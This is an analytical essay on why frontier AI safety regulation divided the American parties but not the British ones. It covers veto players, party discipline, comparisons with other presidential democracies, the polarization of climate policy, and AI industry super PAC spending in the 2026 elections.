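*The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), by Juan Linz, makes the classic argument against presidential government. Voters elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people and neither has to give way. Because the president's term is fixed, a deadlock can last for years. The winner of the presidency also takes the whole executive, which makes compromise less attractive. Linz wanted to explain why democracies collapse, as Chile's did in 1973, so applying his argument to a single policy is a stretch,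 but it fits the deadlock over frontier AI.

Tsebelis proposed counting veto players instead of classifying countries as presidential or parliamentary. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. A British majority government is in effect the country's only veto player, because its party controls the House of Commons, and because the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are all veto players. Policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous or their goals grow further apart. It is also harder to change when each chamber is more united, because fewer of its members might accept a compromise.

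Suppose AI safety rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules). The current rules are at 2, and each veto player accepts any change that brings them closer to what it wants. A president who wants 1 accepts anything from 0 to 2. A legislature that wants 7 accepts anything from 2 to 10. Only 2 is acceptable to both, so nothing changes. If the legislature could act alone, it would move the rules to 7, and a later majority that wanted 1 could move them there.

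On this theory, AI policy should swing in Britain and barely move in the United States. This holds for American statutes, since Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law that anyone could repeal. But an executive order needs only the president's agreement, so when presidents make AI policy by order, the United States also has a single veto player. Policy can then change on the day a new president takes office, as it did when Trump revoked Joe Biden's order. The size of these swings is limited because an order can only use powers the president already has, which don't include creating a licensing system for frontier models.

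Because laws are hard to pass, presidents turn to executive orders, which their successors can easily cancel. The president signs each reversal and the White House issues a statement, so voters can see which party is on which side.

British ministers were at least as free to change course. No act of Parliament protects the AI Security Institute, which survived because Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham wanted to keep it, or at least saw no reason to close it. Labour promised an AI law in 2024 and had the majority to pass one, so the lack of a law is some evidence of what the government wanted. The lack of an American law is much weaker evidence of what members of Congress want, because a bill could have majority support there and still fail.

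### The president's issue

A president can also change how legislators see a proposal. *Dividers, not uniters* (Frances Lee, 2008) examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other votes, even after accounting for the subject of each vote. Lee argues that this is because the president is a highly visible party leader, so senators from his party benefit when he succeeds, while those from the other party gain little and may lose. A bill to test AI models could therefore divide the Senate more once a president had adopted it, even if its text stayed the same.

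The cause is hard to establish, because presidents may choose the more divisive proposals within a subject. On AI, the effect was also slower than one might expect, since the House task force still reached agreement more than a year after Biden signed his order.

Prime ministers are highly visible party leaders too. Rishi Sunak made AI safety his own cause, and Labour did not turn against it. One relevant difference is whether the government needs the opposition's votes. A president who wants a law usually needs some of the other party's senators, who can deny him a success by refusing. Labour has a majority in the Commons and can pass a bill without Conservative votes, so the Conservatives give up little by supporting it. But they would have a good reason to oppose it if they thought that would win over voters.

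### Party discipline

If British parties split over AI, strong party discipline would probably make the split sharper than the American one. The best evidence is *Political Institutions, Competing Principals, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting* (Carey 2005), which uses recorded votes from 17 countries. For each vote, Carey measured a party's unity as the difference between the shares of its members voting yes and no. The earlier example of Left and Right used the same measure, but here it is on a scale from 0 to 1.

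Carey gave close votes more weight, since a few rebels matter most when they could change the result. When a simple majority decides, the weight is:

weight = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − share voting yes|

The House passed the bill containing the AI moratorium by 215 to 214, so that vote gets a weight of almost 1. The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium, the best-known congressional vote on AI regulation, gets a weight of only 0.02, so under this method it provides almost no evidence of how united the parties are.

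The average party unity scores were 0.99 in Australia, 0.96 in New Zealand, 0.82 in Canada, 0.75 in Brazil and 0.70 in the United States. When most members of one party vote for an AI bill and most members of the other vote against it, a unity score of 0.70 in both parties means that 85 percent of one party and 15 percent of the other vote yes, a gap of 70 points. If both parties score 0.99, the gap is 99 points. Britain wasn't in the study, but the party-line Commons vote on the cyber bill looks like the Australian pattern.

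Party discipline keeps dissenters quiet while the parties' leaders agree, but once the leaders disagree, it makes votes split almost entirely along party lines. The lack of partisan conflict in Britain therefore depends on a few people at the top of each party.

Weak party discipline in the United States allows Republicans such as Josh Hawley to work with Democrats on AI safety. Carey argues that parties divide because their legislators often answer to more than one boss. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister usually leads both the government and its party in the legislature. In a presidential system, the president and the party's leaders in the legislature can want different things. Republican senators were in this position during the safety talks of September 2026.

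Carey's results fit this explanation. Being in government raised a party's unity by about 0.11 in parliamentary systems but lowered it by about 0.04 in presidential systems, where governing parties also lost more votes because their own members rebelled. Carey's later version, *Competing Principals, Political Institutions, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting* (2007), extended the data to 19 countries and found the same difference. This counts against the simple idea that a president's party follows his lead. For example, Trump failed to get Congress to preempt state AI laws.

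However, the American votes in the 2005 study date from 1991 to 1998. Lee told the Niskanen Center that members of each party now vote together more and that party leaders have more power over negotiations. Institutions also leave much of the variation in party unity unexplained. Carey's statistical model, which included a party's size and whether it was in government, accounted for only about a tenth of it.

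### Primaries and close elections

In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate, so a member of Congress can lose their seat to someone from their own party. Carey found that parties scored about 0.11 lower on unity where candidates competed against members of their own party, whether in primaries or for personal votes on a party's list. Seven of the 12 countries in the study with elected presidents had no such competition. Primaries therefore influence American politics separately from the presidency.

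The effect of primaries on AI safety policy is hard to predict. A Republican who fears a challenger endorsed by Trump has a reason to avoid safety bills, while one whose primary voters are angry about how chatbots affect children has a reason to support them. Carey's evidence suggests that primaries make parties less unified. Primaries might still push the two parties' positions further apart, but this study doesn't show whether they do.

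Close competition for control of Congress is another separate influence, because a minority that expects to win the next election has less reason to help the majority pass popular laws. In an interview broadcast by the radio station WESA, Lee noted that Democrats held the majority in Congress for 46 of the first 50 years after the New Deal, often by two to one. Republicans saw no way to win a majority, so they had to negotiate to get anything. That began to change when they won the Senate in 1980, and changed further when they won the House in the mid-1990s.

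The United States had a president throughout those years, so the presidency alone can't explain why the parties cooperated more in some decades than in others. Close competition between the parties explains that change better, and frontier AI reached Congress when either party could hope to win the next election. But close competition explains the contrast with Britain less well, because Labour and the Conservatives have taken turns in government for a century, and whichever party is out of office has a strong reason to make the other look bad.

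### Votes in South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil

If presidential systems cause parties to split over AI, parties in other countries with presidents should split too. South Korea and Brazil have presidential systems. Taiwan has a semi-presidential system, in which voters elect the president, the president appoints a premier, and the legislature can vote out the premier's cabinet.

The South Korean count below comes from Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*, and the account of the Brazilian vote comes from Congresso em Foco. For Taiwan, Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) describes the parties' positions, and Focus Taiwan (2025) gives their seat counts.

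| Country and measure | Vote | Party line-up | Were safety provisions contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI framework act | 260–1 with 3 abstentions, December 26, 2024 | Main parties together | Not visibly |
| Taiwan, AI basic act | Passed December 23, 2025. Two opposition parties with 62 of 113 seats carried the one disputed clause. | Opposition against the president's party on that clause | No. The dispute was over whether to name an authority in charge of AI. |
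| Brazil, AI bill | Passed the Senate without a recorded count, December 10, 2024. Still in the lower house. | Deal between government and opposition. Three senators on the right spoke against. | Partly. The dispute was over disinformation. |

South Korea is the clearest evidence against blaming presidential government for the polarization. A National Assembly committee merged 19 AI bills into one and approved it unanimously on November 26, 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly impeached him. This was close to the kind of breakdown Linz feared. The Assembly still passed the act that December, with what Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls overwhelming bipartisan support.

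The committee voted while Yoon was still in power, so the parties were already agreeing before his suspension left them without an active president to fight over. Their cooperation also continued after the presidency changed parties. In December 2025 the Assembly passed an amendment that combined nine bills by bipartisan agreement, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* reported. The amendment dealt with public-sector use of AI and accessibility, so it is better evidence that the parties tend to cooperate than that they agree on safety.

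The South Korean act mainly promotes the AI industry, but it also requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks. This makes it more relevant to frontier AI than most general AI laws. Legislators in a presidential system can evidently support such a binding duty across party lines, at least as part of a larger package that helps domestic companies.

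In Taiwan, the president's party objected to naming an authority because basic laws traditionally don't do so. The law firm K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) explained that the cabinet's own draft had also ruled out a new AI agency. The parties were on bad terms generally, and four days before the act passed, the opposition outvoted the president's party 59 to 49 to extend the legislative session. Still, the act is weak evidence about how parties respond to compulsory rules, because it lists principles such as safety and transparency but has no provisions for enforcing them, as the Taipei Times (2025) noted. An American Republican who opposes mandatory tests could probably have voted for it.

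Brazil's political institutions are the closest match to those of the United States. Of Carey's 17 countries, only these two combine an elected president, a federal structure and competition between candidates of the same party, without confidence votes. Brazil's bill, which sorts AI systems by risk, also has the most trouble of the three. The Senate passed it after almost 200 amendments and an agreement between the party groups, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The senator in charge of the text, from the right-wing Liberal Party, partly made this agreement possible by removing some passages. The dispute was about requirements that AI systems respect "information integrity" and combat disinformation, Brasil de Fato reported.

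The bill then stalled in the lower house. In June 2026 the chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the new text wasn't ready and he still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). In a November column, Leitão blamed the delay on a group of deputies aligned with the big technology platforms (*Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, 2026). One of the most active, Nikolas Ferreira, presents his opposition to such bills as a defense of free speech.

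Ferreira belongs to the same party as the senator who steered the bill through the upper house, so the Liberal Party is divided. Brazil also has many parties, so two-party competition can't have caused the trouble there. The argument about censorship is familiar from the United States, but it concerns what AI systems may say rather than whether companies should test them for catastrophic risks.

These cases show that having a president isn't enough to split parties over AI. But the near-unanimous Korean vote may overstate how much the parties agreed, because where several veto players must agree, the bills that pass are usually those everybody can accept, and divisive ones fail before the final vote. The Korean opposition had a majority and could have passed a harsher bill alone, but the president could have vetoed it. A bill that contained only mandatory tests for frontier models might have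 divided the same legislators.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Veto-player theory predicts which policies a system of government will produce, taking political preferences as given. The example with rules from 0 to 10 assumed from the start that the president wanted 1 and the legislature wanted 7. For the United States, the theory implies that Congress will pass little while presidents change policy by order, and Lee's findings suggest that a president's involvement will widen the gap between the parties. Neither explains why most Republicans in Washington came to prefer a voluntary system while most Democrats wanted a compulsory one.

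The same institutions could also produce agreement. If a Republican president wanted mandatory tests, Democrats who already support them would find it harder to oppose him than Lee's theory suggests, and some Republicans would probably follow him. Britain's institutions protect less against a split than its record so far might suggest. If Conservative leaders decided that AI safety rules burdened business, nearly all their MPs would probably vote that way, and a Conservative government with a majority could repeal Labour's rules without votes from any other party.

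## What climate policy shows about the same explanations

Climate change is the best-studied issue that has split the parties in some democracies and not in others. Its history counts against the idea that parliamentary government prevents polarization. Australia's parties fought over carbon pricing for years, and British Conservatives turned against a climate law that they had helped pass almost unanimously. Two other explanations fit this history better. Parties tend to divide when a domestic industry has much to lose, and voters tend to follow their party's leaders.

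### Voters in many countries

In spring 2016, researchers asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories about their politics and whether humans are causing climate change. The table shows how strongly right-wing or conservative views correlated with doubt that humans are the cause. A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing a person's politics didn't help predict their view of climate change, and 1 would mean that it predicted their view perfectly.

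| Country | System | Left–right scale | Liberal–conservative scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Presidential | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Australia | Parliamentary | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Canada | Parliamentary | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Britain | Parliamentary | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Germany | Parliamentary | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Brazil | Presidential | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| South Korea | Presidential | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Average of all 25 | | 0.09 | 0.08 |

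The correlation was strongest in the United States on both scales. Its presidential system is unlikely to be the reason, because the seven other presidential democracies in the survey averaged only 0.06 on the left–right scale, slightly less than Britain.

Each country supplied only about 160 usable answers, so the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, and the difference between the United States and Australia on the left–right scale could be chance. The wording of the scales also matters. Canada looks more divided than Australia on one scale and less divided on the other, perhaps because Australia's main conservative party is called the Liberal Party, which makes "liberal" a confusing label there.

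On both scales, the correlation tended to be stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person, a rough measure of how much an economy depends on fossil fuels. This fits the idea that polarization follows from what an industry has to lose. But rich countries also tend to emit more, and *The Richer the Country, the Deeper the Climate Divide, Study Finds* (Taylor, 2025) reported that conservatives' lower concern about the climate is more pronounced in wealthier countries. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an industry from that of wealth.

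Voters in parliamentary democracies were already divided over climate change before the 2008 financial crisis. *Political ideology and views about climate change in the European Union* (McCright, Dunlap and Marquart-Pyatt, 2016) used surveys from 25 countries. In the 14 Western European countries, people on the left believed more strongly in climate change and supported action more than people on the right did. The 11 formerly Communist countries had no such divide, probably because climate change was not yet a prominent issue there and because "left" and "right" had different meanings.

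Worldwide, the divide between liberals and conservatives on climate change is typically small. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 51,224 people in 60 countries. In the control group of about 4,300, the more liberal half of each country's respondents averaged 81 out of 100 on belief in climate change and 71 on support for climate policies. The more conservative half averaged 74 and 67. Both halves did about the same amount of a tedious online task that paid for planting trees. The participants were mostly volunteers rather than a representative sample, but the result suggests that being conservative does not by itself lead people to reject climate policy, and that something else must turn a mild difference into a partisan fight.

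### Politicians in parliamentary democracies

Politicians divide over climate change much more than citizens do, even in countries without a powerful president. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, surveyed 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight parliamentary democracies: Australia, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. They asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that humans are causing climate change, and estimated the answers of a typical person on each side:

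| Group | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Citizens | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

The left-right gap among politicians was about three times as large as the gap among citizens. Left-leaning politicians were more convinced than left-leaning citizens, and right-leaning politicians were less convinced than right-leaning citizens. Politicians were more divided than citizens in all eight countries, although some of the samples were small. Only about a fifth of the members of parliament in Australia and Norway took part.

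On AI, the divide is also wide in Congress and narrower among American voters. The same gap between politicians and voters appears on climate change in eight parliamentary democracies, so explaining it doesn't require a presidency or super PACs. Politicians may hold more consistent left–right views than most voters.

Politicians also seem to divide more over measures that impose a cost than over those that offer a benefit. Politicians one standard deviation further right on the political scale were, on average, 0.39 standard deviations less supportive of making plane tickets more expensive, but only 0.26 less supportive of subsidizing electric cars. The dispute in Congress over compulsory testing of frontier models fits this pattern.

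However, parties' official positions have often been closer together than their politicians' beliefs. Pacific Standard's *On Climate Change, the GOP Is an Outlier* describes a 2015 study in which Sondre Båtstrand, a researcher at the University of Bergen, compared the manifestos of nine conservative parties, from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Only the Republicans denied that climate change was a problem, and only they and Australia's Liberals strongly opposed regulating or taxing carbon. Most of the others were open to some state intervention.

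The eight other countries are all parliamentary democracies, which is consistent with the parliamentary explanation, but the United States is the only presidential country in the sample and is unusual in many other ways. The parties' positions were also less stable than they looked. Britain's Conservatives supported a minimum price on carbon, and Canada's Conservatives proposed more renewable energy, yet both parties later campaigned against major climate policies.

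### Australia, Norway and Canada

Australia is the clearest counterexample to the idea that parliamentary government prevents polarization. Both of its main parties promised a carbon-trading system at the 2007 election, which Labor won. In November 2009 the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to support the government's bill. On December 1 his colleagues voted 42 to 41 to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed the deal. The Senate rejected the bill the next day. The Greens also voted against it because they thought it was too weak.

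Labor tried again in 2011, when Julia Gillard's minority government passed a carbon price with the help of the Greens and independents, by 74 votes to 72 in the House of Representatives. Large polluters began paying 23 Australian dollars a tonne in July 2012. Abbott campaigned for repeal, won the 2013 election, and abolished the carbon price in July 2014.

If one Liberal had voted differently in December 2009, Turnbull would have remained leader and the bill would probably have passed. Australian legislators almost always vote with their party, so the change of leader changed how nearly the whole party voted. Strong party discipline did not keep the dispute off the agenda once Abbott saw an advantage in it.

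Norway is also a parliamentary democracy with a large fossil-fuel industry, but its main parties broadly agree on climate policy. Farstad (2016), in *From consensus to polarisation*, compared 18 wealthy democracies and then studied Australia and Norway in detail. Parties polarized where four conditions occurred together: strong fossil-fuel interests, several veto points where opponents could block a law, majoritarian elections, and a pluralist system, in which many interest groups compete to influence the government. Fossil-fuel interests did not polarize the parties in countries with few veto points and a corporatist system, in which the government regularly bargains with large associations of employers and unions.

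The United States meets all four conditions. Britain has majoritarian elections and pluralist lobbying but few veto points, so the theory makes no clear prediction about it. The evidence is also thin, because the four conditions can combine in 16 ways and the comparison covers only 18 countries. Still, Farstad's comparison suggests that the usual contrast between presidential and parliamentary systems may miss the institutions that matter most. How parties win seats and how industries lobby could affect AI policy in any system.

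In Canada, a dispute over carbon pricing ended with the policy's own supporters abandoning part of it. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government passed a national carbon-pricing law in 2018. The Conservatives opposed it, proposed a carbon price of their own in 2021 under Erin O'Toole, and then campaigned to "axe the tax" under Pierre Poilievre. In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, scrapped the charge on consumers' fuel on his first day in office but kept the charge on large industrial emitters. The charge that voters noticed at the gas station went first, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety rules, because they would apply directly to only a few companies.

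### Seventeen years of agreement in Britain

In October 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. A Labour government had proposed it, but David Cameron, the Conservative leader, had made the environment one of his signature issues in order to modernize his party. The act required an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, and the Commons approved the change without a vote.

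The parties agreed more about the 2050 net-zero target than about how to reach it. In *From Green Crap to Net Zero*, Carter and Pearson (2022) describe a mixed Conservative record between 2015 and 2022 and attribute it to the competing political incentives of the party's leaders and to internal division. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new gasoline and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 but still supported the target.

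His successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the target "impossible" in 2025, as Down To Earth's *People with neoliberal views are less likely to support climate-friendly policies* noted. That October she promised to repeal the 2008 act. May called this a catastrophic mistake. By then Reform UK, which rejects net zero, led the Conservatives in the polls. Carter and Pearson had already identified competition from the radical right as a common problem for Europe's center-right parties. The timing suggests that this competition influenced Badenoch, but can't show how much.

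Britain had the same system of government in 2008 and 2025, so the system cannot explain why cross-party agreement on climate policy ended. That agreement lasted while Conservative leaders saw a benefit in it. British AI safety policy also began with a Conservative leader's personal commitment, and the parties have agreed on it for only three years. Climate policy would have looked just as secure in 2011, three years after the Climate Change Act.

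An agreement can achieve a good deal before it breaks. Britain's lasted seventeen years, which would be a very long time in AI. British emissions fell by more than a third between 2008 and 2024, partly because of policies governments adopted to meet the act's targets.

### Whether leaders or voters moved first

Thirty years ago, American Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about climate change. Research on why they later diverged mostly finds that politicians influenced voters, although the influence probably ran both ways.

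In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a record of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used automated text analysis to measure news content over the same period, including cues from politicians. These cues, especially those from Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans were reacting against the other party. Because trends that move together may have a common cause, the two researchers also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether party cues themselves had an effect.

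This is the same reaction to the other side's cue that Ma and Miles found in their trade experiments, but over decades of real politics. Senator Hickenlooper's plan to make AI safety one of his party's main causes could provoke it too.

A comparison with evolution supports the view that leaders moved first. Many conservatives doubt both evolution and human-caused climate change, despite a scientific consensus on each. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who took in more political news were more skeptical about climate change but no more skeptical about evolution. If they had merely distrusted scientists, news should have made little difference to either. Their doubts about climate change seem to have come largely from political rhetoric.

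Voters' economic interests also mattered. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, point out that Republican voters are concentrated in jobs and places that rely on carbon-intensive industries. On this account, Republican leaders were partly responding to their voters. Fossil-fuel companies also worked with the conservative movement for decades to argue against regulation.

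But party leaders don't automatically follow when local interests change. According to Egan and Mullin, four solidly Republican states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) had 38 percent of the country's clean-power capacity, while leading Republicans continued to side with fossil fuels. Egan and Mullin expected the new industry to gain influence within the party. So far it has not gained enough to protect its tax credits. The 2025 tax and spending law, which nearly included the AI moratorium, ended the credits for wind and solar power early.

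The American parties moved apart on climate change before either was internally united on it. When the House passed a cap-and-trade bill for emissions in 2009, more than one in six Democrats voted against it. In 2022 every Democrat in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, and every Republican who voted opposed it. The parties could therefore still split much more sharply over frontier AI, even though both are internally divided on it now.

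The response to ozone depletion shows that the United States can regulate an industry for environmental reasons without such a split. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences reported that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer. By 1978 the government had acted to ban them in most aerosols, and in 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve an international treaty to phase them down. Parts of the chemical industry resisted, but neither party had much reason to defend the old chemicals, because substitutes were being developed and switching was fairly cheap.

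### Where the comparison with AI fails

Coal and oil employ many people in particular places, and in the United States those places tend to elect Republicans. Most of the leading AI companies are in and around San Francisco, which elects Democrats, and they employ relatively few people. If AI followed the climate pattern, Democrats would protect the industry. Some California Democrats did so when they opposed SB 1047, but in Washington it is mostly Republicans who resist binding rules. Jobs in their districts can't be the main reason, so any influence the industry has on them must come from something else, such as donations or the argument about China.

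AI companies also disagree in public about regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while technology trade groups opposed it. Fossil-fuel companies were never completely united either, but they shared an interest in selling fuel. An AI developer that already tests its models may gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same. These disagreements make it harder for a party to adopt a single industry position, but they also let opponents dismiss a rule as a favor to one company.

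The costs also differ. Abbott and Poilievre could tell voters that carbon pricing made electricity or gasoline more expensive. Testing a frontier model adds nothing visible to a household bill, so AI safety rules may be closer to the ozone case. That would change if the rules kept people from using models they relied on at work, or if voters came to believe the rules did so.

Finally, the evidence for the two risks differs. Scientists have more than a century of temperature records and agree that humans are warming the planet, while warnings about losing control of AI are mostly forecasts, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. This makes it easier for politicians to oppose AI safety rules, because they don't have to reject a scientific consensus. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* found lower trust among right-leaning people across 26 countries,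 but some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of AI companies, whom conservatives may judge differently. A single serious incident could also change opinion about AI much faster than slowly rising temperatures changed opinion about the climate.

Climate policy also shows that politicians can support protection against a threat while opposing limits on its source. Egan and Mullin note that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has committed billions of dollars to wetlands and flood protection while blocking policies to cut emissions and avoiding the words "climate change". Agreement on AI may be limited in the same way. Politicians who support protecting hospitals and power stations from AI-enabled attacks may still refuse to restrict the companies that develop the models.

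## What campaign finance and lobbying records show

AI companies' campaign money came too late to have caused the split between the American parties, and candidates of both parties received large sums. Technology leaders' support for Donald Trump began earlier and explains more of the split. But it explains Democrats' hostility to the industry better than Republicans' dislike of binding rules, which predates that support.

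### Unlimited independent spending

In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a congressional candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and a company could give nothing. These limits don't apply to spending that isn't coordinated with the candidate. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that companies and unions may spend as much as they like on independent election messages, reasoning that spending a candidate doesn't control can't corrupt the candidate. Two months later, a federal appeals court concluded that donors may also give unlimited sums to groups that only spend independently. These groups, called super PACs, have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

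### Two AI networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow the approach of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, and back candidates of both parties. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, attributes $50 million of the network's money to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million to OpenAI through its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network supports light federal rules that override state laws.

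Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, although a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

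Each network has one arm for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values. This lets a network tailor its messages to each party's voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on an ad that promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" without mentioning AI. Ads like this are unlikely to polarize opinion on AI safety because they don't tell voters the candidate's views on it.

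The networks' policies are closer than their ads suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some guardrails and differ mainly over preemption. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future supports the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed after winning weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties.

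### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future spent $37.3 million of this. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, $8.2 million opposing a single Democrat, Alex Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans.

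Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, supported candidates from both parties. By December 1 its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and its Republican arm $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Most of the Democratic money went to support one candidate, Bores. If that arm spent $13 to $15 million on him, the network spent only about $4 to $6 million on all other Democrats, less than it spent on Republicans.

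Bores, a New York assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Published totals for the race differ widely:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | February 19 | $1.1M | $0.45M | The two networks, early in the race |
| Brown and colleagues | June 17 | $7.6M | Over $10M | Leading the Future and groups partly funded by Anthropic |
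| Rogelberg | June 26 | $8M | $19M | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs |
| WYSU | July 14 | Over $23M for both sides together | | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sledge | October 29 | $21.3M for both sides together | | The two networks |
| Stan | November 5 | $8.1M | About $15M | The two networks |

The first two rows are low because they date from before the campaign ended. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) appeared four months before the vote, and *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) appeared six days before it. The later totals differ mainly in which groups they include. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts other pro-safety groups as well as Public First, including one funded by the cryptocurrency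 billionaire Chris Larsen that spent $3.3 million. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) also gives a total of more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups. Only Sledge's figure has no clear explanation in its date or scope, and it may leave out some committees or late filings. The best estimate for the two networks is about $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him.

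That one primary therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the $79 million. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, the ones that could change control of Congress. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), $8.5 million into the general election. In a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so money spent there mostly affects which kind of Democrat or Republican wins. If Leading the Future's support for industry-friendly Democrats has any effect, it should bring the parties closer on AI.

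### The results

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda. The attacks may have helped Bores. An advocate for AI safety told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Lasher was the favorite and was backed by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, so the race doesn't show whether the AI money changed the outcome.

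Among candidates in competitive general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina's Senate election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The day after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the network's spending on Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Later figures were $4.8 million from Stan and $5.2 million from the tracker. Late filings probably explain most of the increase.

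CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, as had every Public First candidate except Bores. But a group can raise its success rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as the crypto industry's strategy, and AI money followed a similar pattern.

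In the closest general-election races, most Republicans whom either AI camp supported lost. Public First's successes included a Colorado House race in which it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links Democratic victories partly to anger over data centers. But Democrats did well across the country, so many of these Republicans might have lost even without the industry's support, and the results don't show that the support caused their defeats.

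### Whether money bought positions

People often make three claims about industry influence together: that companies bought politicians' positions, that they scared legislators out of acting, and that technology leaders' alliance with Trump made AI a partisan symbol. The order of events helps distinguish these claims.

| Date | What politicians did | What the industry did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | State Republicans preferred lighter regulation than Democrats did | No AI super PACs existed |
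| December 2023 | Trump promised to cancel Joe Biden's AI order | |
| June–July 2024 | The Republican platform promised repeal | Sacks hosted a Trump fundraiser. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. |
| December 2024–January 2025 | Trump appointed Sacks and repealed the order | Companies and executives gave to Trump's inauguration |
| May 2025 | House Republicans passed the moratorium on state AI rules | |
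| August 2025 | | Leading the Future launched |
| November 2025 | | Leading the Future made Bores its first target |

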